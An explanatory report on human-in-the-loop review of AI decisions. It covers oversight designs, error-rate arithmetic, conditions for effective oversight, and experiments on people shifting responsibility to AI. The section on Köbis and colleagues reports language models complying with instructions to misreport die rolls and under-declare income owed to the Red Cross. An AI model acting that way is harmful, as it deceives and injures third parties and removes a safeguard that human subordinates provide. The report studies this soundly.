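# The human in the loop: when human review of AI decisions works, and when it lets people evade responsibility

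## What a human reviewer of AI decisions is meant to add

A human in the loop is a person who must approve, change or reject an AI system's output before it takes effect. That person is the reviewer, and her decision to depart from the AI's recommendation is an override. Examples of reviewers include a radiologist who confirms a bleed that a program has marked on a brain scan, a benefits officer who signs off a computer's finding of fraud, and a programmer who clicks "allow" each time a coding agent prompts for permission to run a command. The phrase is older than current AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where she authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where her responses are used for further training.

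Companies, hospitals and public agencies appoint human reviewers because automated systems make mistakes and someone has to answer for them. Some laws now also require a reviewer. Appointing a reviewer does not guarantee a real review, because she may lack the time, information or authority to overrule the system, or have little desire to examine the case. A nominal review, in which she signs off without examining the case, can look exactly like a real one on paper.

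### Approving, monitoring and handing over

People use "in the loop" for quite different jobs. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, separate them by what happens if the person does nothing. If she has to approve each output, the process stops without her, and Baum and Laux call her a gate. They call her a switch if she monitors a system that runs by default and can step in, since the output goes through unless she acts. This position is usually called "on the loop". An organisation can also hand the decision over to the system entirely, with nobody approving or watching, which Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call "off the loop".

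The same car can involve all of these. In an example from Baum and Laux, the driver has to confirm every lane change, so she is in the loop for those decisions. The car picks its own route around traffic unless she objects, which puts her on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for her to correct, though she may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

The difference between a gate and a switch is easy to miss because they are adjacent on a well-known scale of automation levels. At level 5, a gate, the computer acts if the human approves. At level 6, a switch, it acts unless she vetoes the action within a limited time. The difference is large when a reviewer has stopped paying attention, because if she does nothing, a bad output is blocked at level 5 but released at level 6.

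Baum and Laux accept that a person whose sign-off is mandatory is fully in the loop, even if she only rubber-stamps decisions. But they deny that a rubber-stamper provides oversight, a word they reserve for someone prepared and positioned to monitor the system and intervene. On their account, a well-trained monitor with a working off switch can protect people better than a bored approver. They also see a difficulty in asking one person to do both jobs, because someone who has to act for the process to run is part of what she is supposed to judge. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines oversight more broadly, as supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with authority to influence its operation or effects. An approver can meet that definition.

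### Catching errors and answering for them

Crootof and colleagues, who are law professors, list nine reasons a policymaker might want a human involved in an automated decision. Some are unrelated to accuracy, such as slowing the process down, protecting the dignity of the person affected, or saving a job. The two that matter most for this report are catching errors and keeping someone answerable. These correspond to safety and accountability, which people often give as reasons for putting a human in the loop, according to *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025).

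Michigan's unemployment agency illustrates the first. Its automated system flagged people for fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unread. If people did not reply, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues recount that a later audit found 93% of the system's fraud findings wrong, compared with 44% where a human had reviewed the allegation. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not reliably measure what the reviewers added, and 44% is still a dreadful error rate for accusations of fraud. After a class action, the state nonetheless committed to involving a human in every fraud determination.

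An organisation can hold a person answerable for a system's errors even if that person does not catch them. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. The captain had switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards and allowed helmsmen to transfer steering control without realising it. The Navy found him at fault and charged him with homicide. It then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system, and Crootof and colleagues report no known consequences for anyone who had developed or deployed it. The captain was operating the system, not reviewing an AI's decisions, but a reviewer can be held responsible in the same way. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* of oversight that gives people the responsibility for preventing harm without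 the power to prevent it.

A design can also reduce errors while making reviewers feel less responsible for the outcome. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people watch ten flights of a simulated delivery drone. Each flight ran into trouble, and the participant then had seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving some participants with six choices and others with four, two or one. In the nine scored rounds, it never removed the right action. Participants with one action left made better and faster decisions than everyone else, while cutting the choices from six to four or two brought no detectable gain. After the tenth flight, which crashed whatever anyone did, those with one action also felt less morally responsible than the rest. So the only design that measurably reduced errors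 was the one that left no real choice. The online participants presumably had little drone experience, and the study measured how responsible they felt, not how much blame they deserved. The AI's restrictions were also always sound, which is the case where a reviewer matters least.

### The arithmetic of review

Whether review reduces errors depends on three numbers. Call the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong e. The detection rate, h, is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. The false override rate, f, is the share of the AI's correct outputs that she wrongly changes. After review, the errors left are the ones she missed plus the ones she made:

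final error rate = e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

Suppose an AI decides 1,000 cases with an error rate (e) of 5%, and a reviewer corrects 60% of its errors (h) but wrongly changes 4% of its correct outputs (f). The AI gets 50 cases wrong, and the reviewer corrects 30 of them, leaving 20. She also introduces errors into 38 of the 950 correct outputs. The total is 58 errors, eight more than without review. The reviewer doesn't look incompetent, since she catches most of the mistakes and leaves 96% of the correct outputs alone. She still adds more errors than she removes because the AI's correct outputs outnumber its errors nineteen to one.

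Review lowers the error rate only if the corrections, eh, outnumber the spoiled cases, (1 − e)f. Rearranged, h/f has to exceed (1 − e)/e. At a 5% error rate that threshold is 19, and she manages 15. To break even she would have to catch 76% of the errors, or else wrongly change no more than 30 of the 950 correct outputs. The same reviewer does well with a worse AI and badly with a better one:

| AI error rate | AI's errors per 1,000 | Errors she misses | Errors she adds | Total after review | h/f needed |
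|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 32 | 112 | 4 |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 38 | 58 | 19 |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 40 | 44 | 99 |

The bottom row of the table overstates the reviewer's contribution, because it keeps h at 60%. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis of AI output in high-loss domains, points out that human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so h probably falls as the AI improves and its errors become rarer.

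However, the formula counts every error alike, and missing a tumour is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. In the worked example, review is worth having once a missed error does about 1.3 times the harm of a wrongly changed output (38 divided by 30), a condition that many settings easily meet. An error rate also doesn't show the total number of errors. *Flow-by-Flow* describes a hypothetical review agency whose error rate halves while AI-assisted development triples the applications it receives, so harmful approvals rise by half.

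Telling reviewers to be more suspicious is not a simple solution. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person tries to distinguish a real signal from noise. In those terms, h is the hit rate and f is the false alarm rate. A reviewer who only lowers her threshold for objecting raises both. To raise h without raising f, she needs better information about the case or more skill at reading it.

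Real reviewers do sometimes make decisions less accurate than the model's alone. In a deception-detection experiment, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged whether statements were truthful or deceptive after seeing a model's prediction. The better model was right about 90% of the time. People using it were right 76% of the time, and would have been right close to 89% of the time if they had accepted all its predictions. By the formula, those figures imply that they overturned between 15% and 27% of the model's correct calls, depending on how many of its mistakes they fixed. With a weak model, people were right 57% of the time, which was not significantly better than the model alone. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited in the same paper, found that human–AI collaboration tended to help on tasks where people already outperformed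 the AI and to hurt where the AI was ahead.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports an exception to this tendency. A default judgment is a court's ruling against a party who never responded, and someone has to check that the filing meets a list of requirements before the court grants one. People working unaided did worse than the AI assistant on every requirement. Working with it, they caught the majority of its mistakes, and on most requirements they did better than the assistant alone. They accepted some of its bad recommendations, but they gained more accuracy from the good ones than they lost. A plausible reason for the difference is that a reviewer can check the AI against a definite legal requirement, but has very little to check it against when judging whether a stranger is truthful.

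### When checking is worth the reviewer's while

The formula takes h as given. In practice h depends heavily on whether the reviewer examines the case at all, and examining cases costs her something. The condition below is a simplification made for this text, not a result from the literature. A reviewer checks a case when

(believed error rate) × (chance of catching an error) × (what a caught error is worth to her) > (cost of checking)

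If a reviewer believes the AI errs 5% of the time, would catch an error 60% of the time if she looked, and values a catch at 100 units, her expected benefit from checking is 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3 units. That is more than the 2 units of effort a check takes, so she checks. If she instead believes the error rate is 2%, the expected benefit falls to 1.2 units and she approves without looking, even though the AI has not changed.

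A reviewer who overrates the AI expects fewer errors, so she sees less reason to check. If nobody will ever trace a missed error back to her, only her conscience and professional pride give her a reason to catch it. A heavy workload also gives her less reason to check, since minutes spent on one case come out of the next, and haste lowers her chance of catching anything. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave subject experts 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exam exercises with 41 answers each, which left under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer anyway, and found it ineffective and frustrating. Users of AI agents face a similar problem. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which an agent asks permission so often that its user stops paying attention to what she approves.

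A more accurate AI makes the condition harder to meet, even for a reviewer whose beliefs are accurate. With the numbers above, a catch has to be worth more than 67 units to her at a 5% error rate, and more than 333 at 1%. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a similar formal result by Bastani and Cachon, that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI's accuracy improves. The paper adds that pay doesn't increase capacity, because even a motivated reviewer has limited hours.

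The 100 units measure what catching the error is worth to the reviewer. It may be worth a hundred times that to the person wrongly accused of fraud, but his benefit doesn't enter her calculation unless she cares about him or somebody holds her accountable for what happens to him. Her 2% figure may come from a misleading sales brochure, or she may have settled on it because a low figure lets her go home. The product is 1.2 either way, but the two cases need different remedies. People don't literally calculate this, and some who fully intend to check still miss errors because of automation bias, the habit of going along with an automated system's recommendation, or its failure to raise an alert, despite evidence that it is wrong.

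### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues treat reducing risk as the main aim of oversight, and hold that a person oversees effectively if and only if she meets four conditions.

According to Sterz and colleagues, a human overseer needs causal power, which means she can make enough of a difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work doesn't give her this power, and neither does a right to object in an office that ignores objections by default. They call these "pseudo-options". She also needs epistemic access, which is sufficient but not necessarily perfect knowledge of her decision situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it. She needs self-control, which means she can decide on any course open to her and follow through. A drunk or exhausted overseer lacks it, and so might a healthy one whose job is so dull that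 no normal person could stay focused on it. She also needs fitting intentions, which means she has to want to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone else's interests.

The terms "sufficient" and "fitting" are deliberately vague because what they require differs between a factory robot and a university admissions tool, and because effectiveness comes in degrees. They therefore give regulators no threshold.

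The fourth condition is that the reviewer has fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues argue that the other three, causal power, epistemic access and self-control, are together enough to make a person morally responsible. Their formula is therefore "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". Without fitting intentions, a reviewer may not bother to stop an error even though she has the power, knowledge and self-control to do so. She would be entirely to blame, which is enough for an organisation that wants only someone to hold responsible, but her review would not have prevented the error.

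A reviewer with bad intentions in this sense is seldom malicious, although Sterz and colleagues do mention a racist who overrides an admissions system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. More often the reviewer lacks motivation or has a competing interest. Their example is a hiring manager who must correct unfairness in an AI's shortlist but also invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if she can correct the unfairness only by inviting people who look weaker on paper. Of the sixteen factors they list as helping or hindering review, accountability is the hardest to classify because it may do either. Having to explain herself may make a reviewer more attentive, but if only overrides require a written report, it may stop her overriding an output she doubts. The EU's AI Act is concerned with people's actions rather than their motives, and Sterz and colleagues find little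 in it that corresponds directly to the fourth condition.

Motive also affects the other three conditions. Sterz and colleagues count motivation among the things that sustain a reviewer's self-control and her knowledge of the situation, and the damage to her knowledge is the hardest to see. A reviewer who would rather not check has a reason to think well of the AI and to avoid looking up its error record. If she does either, she knows less than she could have, and can sincerely say that she saw nothing wrong.

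## How people inflate an AI's competence to justify handing over a decision

A reviewer may think highly of an AI because it is convenient to do so, rather than because the evidence supports it. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, looked for such self-serving beliefs in people who could pass a moral decision to an AI. Their experiments build on older research, which did not involve machines, into how people excuse selfish choices and why they delegate uncomfortable ones.

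### Moral wiggle room

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, had people divide money between themselves and a stranger. Option A paid the decider $6 and the stranger $1, while option B paid each of them $5. When deciders could see all these figures, 74% chose B, which paid them $1 less and the stranger $4 more.

Other deciders saw only their own payoffs. A coin flip had settled whether the stranger's payoffs were the ones above or swapped. If they were swapped, A was better for both people. Deciders could click a button to find out for free, but about half didn't. When the two players' interests conflicted, only 37% of deciders now chose the generous option. Three quarters of those who had looked chose it, and none of the others did.

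Generosity cost a dollar in both versions, but in the second a decider could take the $6 without knowing whether it would hurt anyone. This kind of ambiguity is called moral wiggle room. It lets people act in their own interest while still seeing themselves as decent.

Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment on the original experiment, suspected that some people had stayed ignorant only because they didn't want to make an extra click or wait for their money. They replaced the button with two folders, one that revealed the stranger's payoffs and one that didn't, so that either choice took the same effort. They also arranged the payments so that even the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. Slightly more than half of the deciders still opened the folder that didn't reveal the payoffs, and the generous share fell from 78% to 22%. But there were only 27 deciders, and most of the few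 who learned that their interests conflicted with the stranger's took the $6 anyway, so the experiment is better evidence that generosity dropped overall than of how much ignorance contributed.

Few people know how well a given AI system makes a given kind of decision, so someone who wants to be rid of the decision can take advantage of that ambiguity and assume the system is competent.

### Shifting responsibility to another person

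Responsibility shifting means handing a decision to another agent to feel, or be held, less responsible for it. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, working paper 2008, journal version 2012) measured it in a four-player game. One player could split a sum equally among all four, choose an unfair split that favoured herself and a second player at the expense of the other two, or pass the choice to the second player. The other two could then punish the first player, the second, or both.

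The first two players always had the same financial interests, so delegating the choice did not give it to someone with more reason to be fair, and everyone could see that. Delegating still shifted responsibility, in that players who delegated were punished less for an unfair split. Bartling and Fischbacher concluded that the prospect of shifting responsibility was a powerful motive for delegating. Their measure of responsibility also predicted punishment better than measures based on a dislike of inequality or a wish to repay unkindness.

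A reviewer rarely earns more when an AI's error goes through, but relief from responsibility can be enough of a motive to hand over a decision. Hüholt and Szech cite work by Steffel and colleagues, who found that people are more likely to delegate choices they make for others, especially choices between two bad outcomes. These people cared more about whether the delegate could take over the responsibility than about the delegate's expertise.

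### Two charities and two possible delegates

Hüholt and Szech gave each participant a choice between two donations, which the researchers would make in the participant's name. The default was $5 to the Against Malaria Foundation, enough for one child's mosquito net. The alternative was $7 to Helen Keller International, enough for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The charity evaluator GiveWell ranked both among its top programmes, so neither was an obvious mistake. The choice did not affect participants' pay, and the researchers carried out the decisions of about one participant in ten.

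Before choosing, half the participants could delegate the decision to an AI, and half could delegate it to another participant, whose own decision the researchers would then copy. Participants who delegated never learned which charity received the money, while those who kept the decision had 20 seconds to make it.

Earlier research suggested that people would avoid the AI. In 2018, Bigman and Gray found that people objected to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decisions turned out well. But much of this research asked people to judge hypothetical cases or comment as observers, while the participants in Karlsruhe had a decision of their own that they could hand over.

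The first study had 800 participants, mostly students. Of those offered an AI, 17% delegated, compared with 6.75% of those offered a human. Some participants had to choose which of two donation vouchers to destroy instead of which donation to make. Hüholt and Szech expected this unpleasant version to increase delegation, particularly to the AI, but it made no significant difference. That is hard to explain if people delegate to shift responsibility, because destroying a child's vitamin supplements ought to weigh more heavily than paying for them.

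The second study had 4,843 participants in Germany and the United States. The samples were representative by age and gender, and in the United States also by ethnicity. Half of the participants were told that their decision was hypothetical. Overall, 27.8% delegated to the AI and 18.32% to a human, and this gap did not differ significantly between the two countries.

Reluctance to burden a stranger does not seem to explain why people avoided the human delegate. In a follow-up with 592 Americans, some participants read a notice in red type saying that the stranger had already decided and would not need to do anything. The share who delegated to a human was 11.6% with the notice and 11% without it.

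| Participants in Hüholt and Szech | Stakes | Delegated to AI | Delegated to a human | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly students, Karlsruhe | Real | 17.0% | 6.75% | 10.3 |
| Germany and US | Real | 29.74% | 15.93% | 13.8 |
| Germany and US | Hypothetical | 25.92% | 20.67% | 5.3 |
| US follow-up | Real | 18.6% | 11.0% | 7.6 |

The preference for the AI over a human stranger is therefore fairly solid, but at least 70% of participants in every group kept the decision for themselves.

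### What delegators gave as their reasons

In the first study, participants explained their choice in their own words. Of those who delegated to the AI, 44.12% wrote that it would make a better decision, compared with 3.70% of those who delegated to a human. But 19.12% of those who delegated to the AI wrote that they wanted to hand over responsibility, compared with 44.44% of those who delegated to a human.

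These percentages cover small, unequal groups of 68 people who delegated to the AI and 27 who delegated to a human, out of about 400 in each condition. About 13 people in the AI group and 12 in the human group mentioned responsibility, so the AI did not noticeably change how many people openly wanted to get rid of responsibility. But 30 people said they chose the AI because they believed it would decide better, while only one person gave that reason for choosing a human.

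Participants had very little basis for that belief, because the researchers told them nothing about how the AI worked or how good it was. The AI was a neural network trained on the decisions of participants who had chosen a charity themselves, so it imitated the same sort of people whose decisions participants got when they delegated to a human. Hüholt and Szech compare the AI's role in these explanations to that of a "magic wizard". They suspect that people say the AI will decide better because that sounds more presentable than admitting they would rather not decide.

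In the second study, participants ticked their reasons from a list. As before, those who delegated to the AI chose "better decision" more often, but they were about as likely as the others to tick that they wanted to hand over responsibility. People in the hypothetical condition ticked that reason more often, whichever delegate they had. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people admit to the motive more readily when the choice has no real consequences. That is plausible, but under the same theory the motive should also be weaker in that case, so these answers are a weak test of the theory.

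### Real and hypothetical decisions

If people delegate to escape responsibility, they should do so more when the decision has real consequences. People did delegate to the AI modestly more often when the decision was real (29.74%) than when it was hypothetical (25.92%), but they delegated to a human less often (15.93% for real decisions and 20.67% for hypothetical ones). Hüholt and Szech had not predicted this. They suggest that people who face a real choice feel that if a human is going to decide, it should be them.

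The paper says that delegation to AI was 40% less likely in hypothetical decisions than in real ones, which misdescribes the result. Delegation to the AI was about 13% less likely. The 40% comes from an odds ratio of 0.60 for the interaction between the type of delegate and the stakes, where odds are the share who delegate divided by the share who don't. Moving from real to hypothetical decisions multiplied the odds of delegating to the AI by 0.83 and the odds of delegating to a human by 1.38, and 0.83 divided by 1.38 is 0.60. The ratio therefore measures how much the AI's advantage over the human shrank, and more than half of the shrinkage came from people becoming more willing to delegate to the human.

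A difference in effort also complicates the comparison. Participants who kept a real decision had to choose between the charities against a countdown, whereas those who kept a hypothetical one never had to choose. Delegating a real decision therefore saved some effort. This could explain why participants delegated slightly more to the AI when the decision was real, but not why they delegated less to the human, since delegating to either saved the same effort.

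Hüholt and Szech also asked how responsible people felt, how responsible they wanted to be, and whether they had a moral duty to decide. On the average of these three five-point ratings, people who delegated to a human scored 0.76 points lower than people who kept the decision. When the delegate was an AI, the difference was a full point. Most of the extra difference comes from the people who kept the decision, who gave higher ratings when the alternative was an AI. Based on the regression coefficients, people who delegated gave similar ratings in both cases, about 3.1 for the AI and 3.2 for the human. The larger difference therefore does not by itself show that delegating to an AI relieves people of more responsibility. People also chose whether to delegate, so those who already wanted less responsibility may have delegated more.

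### Did people talk themselves into it?

The evidence for self-serving beliefs comes from how participants in the second study rated AI. All of them, including those who could delegate only to a human, rated their agreement with three statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5: that an AI could make a better decision than they could in this situation, that they had full confidence in its ability to decide well, and that AI can make good moral decisions.

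Among people who could delegate to the AI, the average rating of AI was 2.81 when the decision was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Among people who could delegate only to a human, it was 2.47 either way. People were assigned to these groups at random, so the difference can't reflect what they thought of AI beforehand. Hüholt and Szech's interpretation is that people adopted a flattering view of AI only when they had a real decision to make and an AI to take it, because only then was such a view useful to them.

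The shift is small, with a standardised size of d = 0.17. A randomly chosen person from the real condition would rate the AI higher than one from the hypothetical condition about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Both averages are also below the midpoint of 3, so on average participants doubted the AI's moral judgement in both conditions, though slightly less in the real one.

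The average change in ratings may understate the change among people who delegated, because most participants kept the decision and had nothing to excuse. If the whole shift came from the 30% who delegated a real decision to the AI, their ratings would have risen by roughly 0.6 points each. The regression results imply that people who delegated rated the AI at about 3.5, compared with 2.4 for those who could have delegated but didn't. These figures don't show whether a higher opinion of the AI led people to delegate or resulted from delegating. For that reason, Hüholt and Szech's main test compares the randomly assigned groups regardless of who delegated.

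Participants also rated the AI only after deciding whether to delegate, so it is unclear which came first, the inflated rating or the decision. Some may have inflated its competence to justify delegating, while others may have delegated on impulse and looked for a justification afterwards. Asking people to rate the AI before they knew they could delegate to it, and again afterwards, would help to separate the two. The distinction matters less for a reviewer with a queue of cases than it does for the theory, because she can use a belief she adopted to excuse one unchecked approval to excuse the next.

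The pattern could also arise without any self-serving motive. In the real condition with an AI delegate, participants learned that university researchers were prepared to let the AI allocate actual donations, and they might reasonably have inferred that it was competent. Participants in the hypothetical condition, and those who could delegate only to a human, had no such reason to think so. That inference would raise ratings only in the group that Hüholt and Szech identify, and their design doesn't rule it out.

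The results of a separate questionnaire complicate both readings. Participants rated how far an AI can think, plan and show foresight, and how far it can feel things such as empathy, guilt and pain. Ratings of thinking and planning did not change between real and hypothetical decisions. Ratings of feeling rose slightly for people with an AI delegate, from 1.70 to 1.83. People who took the researchers' trust as a sign of competence would more naturally have raised their ratings of foresight. Hüholt and Szech argue that people see a lack of feeling as the main reason to keep AI away from moral decisions, so a person with a motive to delegate would want to weaken that objection. Even so, both averages for feeling are close to the bottom of the scale.

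The experiments also did not vary ambiguity, which is central to moral wiggle room. Dana, Weber and Kuang did vary it, and found that people were less generous when there was more of it. Hüholt and Szech told all participants equally little about the AI, so they could not show that ambiguity helps people inflate its competence. They expect that telling people more about the AI would increase delegation by making them trust it more. That may be right if the information is favourable. But if ambiguity lets people overrate the AI, accurate information about a mediocre system should reduce delegation.

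### Taking intelligence for morality

People may also sincerely overrate an AI's moral judgement. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine preregistered studies in which the 3,895 participants tended to assume that a more intelligent AI would be more moral. The participants had no decision to avoid and nothing to gain from rating the AI highly.

In one of these studies, people read about either a man called Tom or a system called OmegaAI. Some read that their subject went from very low to superhuman intelligence, Tom by taking a pill and OmegaAI through an advance in machine learning. They then rated Tom's morality about 0.2 points higher than before on a seven-point scale, and OmegaAI's about 1.1 points higher.

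Part of this inference is reasonable, because understanding moral norms takes intelligence. Myers and Everett separated moral competence, such as knowing the norms and predicting harm, from moral motivation, such as wanting to avoid harm and be fair. They also told participants to understand intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those goals were. After the breakthrough, ratings of moral competence rose by about 2.4 points for both Tom and OmegaAI, while ratings of moral motivation rose by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.75 for OmegaAI. Participants had learned only that OmegaAI was better at achieving its goals, but they inferred that its motives had improved too. They also trusted OmegaAI more after the change (d = 1.05, a large effect), while their trust in Tom did not rise significantly.

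Myers and Everett consider it risky to infer good values from intelligence. Some AI safety researchers defend the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent agent can have almost any goals. More capable models currently tend to match human moral intuitions better, but Myers and Everett attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. A person who makes the inference will often be right about models with that training, but will have no warning when someone releases a capable model without it.

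Sincere belief in the AI's competence explains much of what happened with the two charities. A participant has little reason to think that a random stranger would choose better than she would, but she may honestly think that an AI would. That belief is enough to produce both the general preference for the AI and the popularity of "better decision" as a reason, without any self-deception. It does not explain the difference between real and hypothetical decisions as well, because an AI is no more intelligent when the money is real, and participants did not rate it as a better thinker or planner.

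So the two accounts explain different parts of the evidence, and the sincere one probably explains more. Myers and Everett found effects several times larger than the shift in ratings with real stakes. The comparison is rough, because they varied the AI's described intelligence from very low to superhuman, which is far cruder than changing the stakes. Their studies also used brief descriptions of imaginary systems and mainly British participants, and asked people about trust, not whom they would let decide.

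### Other tests of convenient beliefs about machines

*What to Blame?* (Coutts, Gerhards and Murad, 2024) found self-serving beliefs about human partners but not about machines. In the study, 426 students took a quiz, were each paired with a human or a virtual robot, and got feedback on how the pair had done. Students with a human partner gave more weight to good news than to bad when they judged themselves and their partner. They became overconfident and were reluctant to swap partners even when a swap might have helped. Students paired with a robot gave roughly equal weight to good and bad news, and formed more accurate beliefs.

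Murad concludes that people may overestimate a human colleague's ability in order to justify delegating to them, which closely resembles Hüholt and Szech's theory. She expects overconfidence to be less of a problem when people work with an AI tool. However, the students working with a robot had a different temptation from the donors, because a flattering view of their partner helped them think well of their own performance rather than avoid a moral choice. They also received repeated feedback on results, while donors who delegated never learned the outcome.

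Two other studies that Hüholt and Szech cite are more favourable to their theory, though neither shows that people inflated the machine's competence. Dong and Bocian found in 2024 that people held an AI more responsible for wrongdoing they had committed with it than for wrongdoing someone else had committed with it, which suggests that people can adjust their beliefs about a machine to suit themselves. In the same year, Freisinger and Schneider gave participants a fictional decision about layoffs and interviewed them about their reasons. Participants' main reason for delegating to AI was relief from the burden of responsibility.

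### From delegating to reviewing

Hüholt and Szech conclude that their findings cast doubt on the human in the loop, since review may fail if people would rather exploit ambiguity than engage critically. They word this cautiously, and it is an extrapolation, because no participant saw, approved or corrected an AI's output. Participants who delegated left the loop completely, while a reviewer stays in it and puts her name to the result. The donation also had no wrong answer, so the study could not measure how often people catch errors.

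A reviewer can still delegate in practice by approving everything. She may find this easier than the donors did, because she never has to explicitly hand over the decision. But she usually has training and a professional duty to look, and she may learn how good the system is by seeing many of its outputs. The experiments can't show which of these differences matters more.

In the worked example from the previous section, the reviewer stops checking once she puts the AI's error rate below about 3.3%. Overrating the AI slightly would change her behaviour if her honest estimate were 3.5%, but not if it were 10%. A small self-serving bias would do the most harm when the AI is already fairly good and the reviewer is close to no longer checking.

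A 2023 experiment by Krügel and colleagues, which Hüholt and Szech also cite, comes closer to human review. People left a machine's decision uncorrected when it benefited them. They didn't need to overrate the machine to do this, since a person can know that an output is wrong and let it stand because the error suits her.

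## How people avoid finding out what the AI does or whether it is right

A person who would rather not check an AI can persuade herself that it is good, or she can avoid learning much about it. Wilful ignorance means declining available information because it would make a convenient choice harder to justify. Some of the deciders in Dana, Weber and Kuang's experiment seem to have done this when they took $6 for themselves without pressing a free button that would have shown what the other player would receive.

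Someone using an AI can give it a vague instruction without asking how the AI will carry it out, or accept its recommendation without asking for the reasons. She can also notice that an output is wrong and sign off without correcting it, and the record will look the same as if she hadn't noticed.

### Vague instructions

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when they can get a machine to cheat without telling it how. It used a standard test of honesty, in which participants see a die roll, report the number, and earn one cent for each point they report. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

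In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to four conditions. One group reported the die rolls themselves, while the other three had to leave the reporting to a simple program. Of these three, one group wrote a rule for every possible roll, such as "if the die shows 1, report 1". Another chose whether the program would learn from example reports that were honest, sometimes inflated, or all sixes. The last group set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

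A second study, with 801 people, let participants in the three program conditions report the rolls themselves if they preferred. The results for those who did use the program were almost the same as in the first study:

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant specified | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Each number | About 95% |
| A program following rules | What to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
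| A program learning from examples | Which of three sets to use | About 50% |
| A program pursuing a goal | A position on the dial | 12–16% |

A participant who writes the rule "if the die shows 1, report 6" has written the lie herself. If she instead turns a dial to "maximize profit", she only names a goal that most participants presumably had, and the program's algorithm determines which rolls to inflate. She doesn't know what numbers it will report, and can tell herself that she never asked it to lie. The example sets weaken this excuse, because two of them show inflated numbers. But the researchers deliberately showed only five reports for the ten rolls in each set, to leave some uncertainty about what the program would do.

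Deniability can't explain all the results in the table. Honesty fell by about 20 points even when people wrote explicit rules, which left them almost nothing to deny. Köbis and colleagues had not expected this drop. Perhaps people find it easier to have a program make a false report than to make one themselves.

The figure for the dial also needs some caution, because only one of its seven positions counted as honest. People who set it at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time, which is roughly what happened. The main findings held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead, and the dial results held when they relabelled the dial's two ends, but careless clicking would have inflated those results too. However, people writing rules had far more ways to be dishonest, and three quarters of them were still honest. The evidence that vague instructions increase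 cheating is good, but the exact size of the increase is less certain.

Participants also sought out the vaguer methods less than the researchers had predicted. In the second study, about half delegated, whichever method they had. In later experiments, participants tried reporting the rolls themselves and delegating to both a human and a machine. Of these participants, 74% said they would rather do the task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. So people took advantage of deniability when they had it, but there is little sign here that they looked for it. Tontrup and Sprigman did find people going out of their way to involve an AI. In their dictator game, in which one person divides money with another, about 35% involved ChatGPT and then gave less. Involving it took them extra time, so a wish to save effort can't explain the choice.

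### What happens to a dishonest instruction

People now mostly instruct AI systems in ordinary language, which can be as precise as a rule or as vague as a goal. Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions for the die-roll task, once for a human agent and once for an AI. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, which is close to the rate with explicit rules. Instructions for the AI did not ask for cheating significantly more often than instructions for the human did.

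When instructed to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. Human agents complied with only about 25% to 40% of such instructions across this task and a second one about tax, even though refusing cost them money. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

In the tax task, people earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. The AI models complied less often here, about 60% of the time. When told to declare nothing, 35% of the human agents and 35% of the machines refused outright and declared everything. But 39% of the humans declared part of the income, compared with 4% of the machines, which still left the Red Cross with more money.

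Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. General reminders about fairness and integrity worked less well than a blunt prohibition on misreporting placed at the end of the user's message. They point out that such prohibitions are hard to use at scale because someone has to write a separate one for every task.

These results matter for review because a reluctant subordinate is also a safeguard. A clerk who receives a dubious order may refuse it, soften it, or ask what her manager meant. If an organisation replaces her with a compliant system, the reviewer at the end of the process has to catch any orders she would have stopped.

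### Errors that pay the reviewer

A reviewer can at least see what the system has produced. *Algorithms as partners in crime* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports online experiments on whether people in that position correct a machine's unethical decisions. The experiments compared an arrangement in which a person decided and a machine could correct her with one in which the machine decided and the person could correct it.

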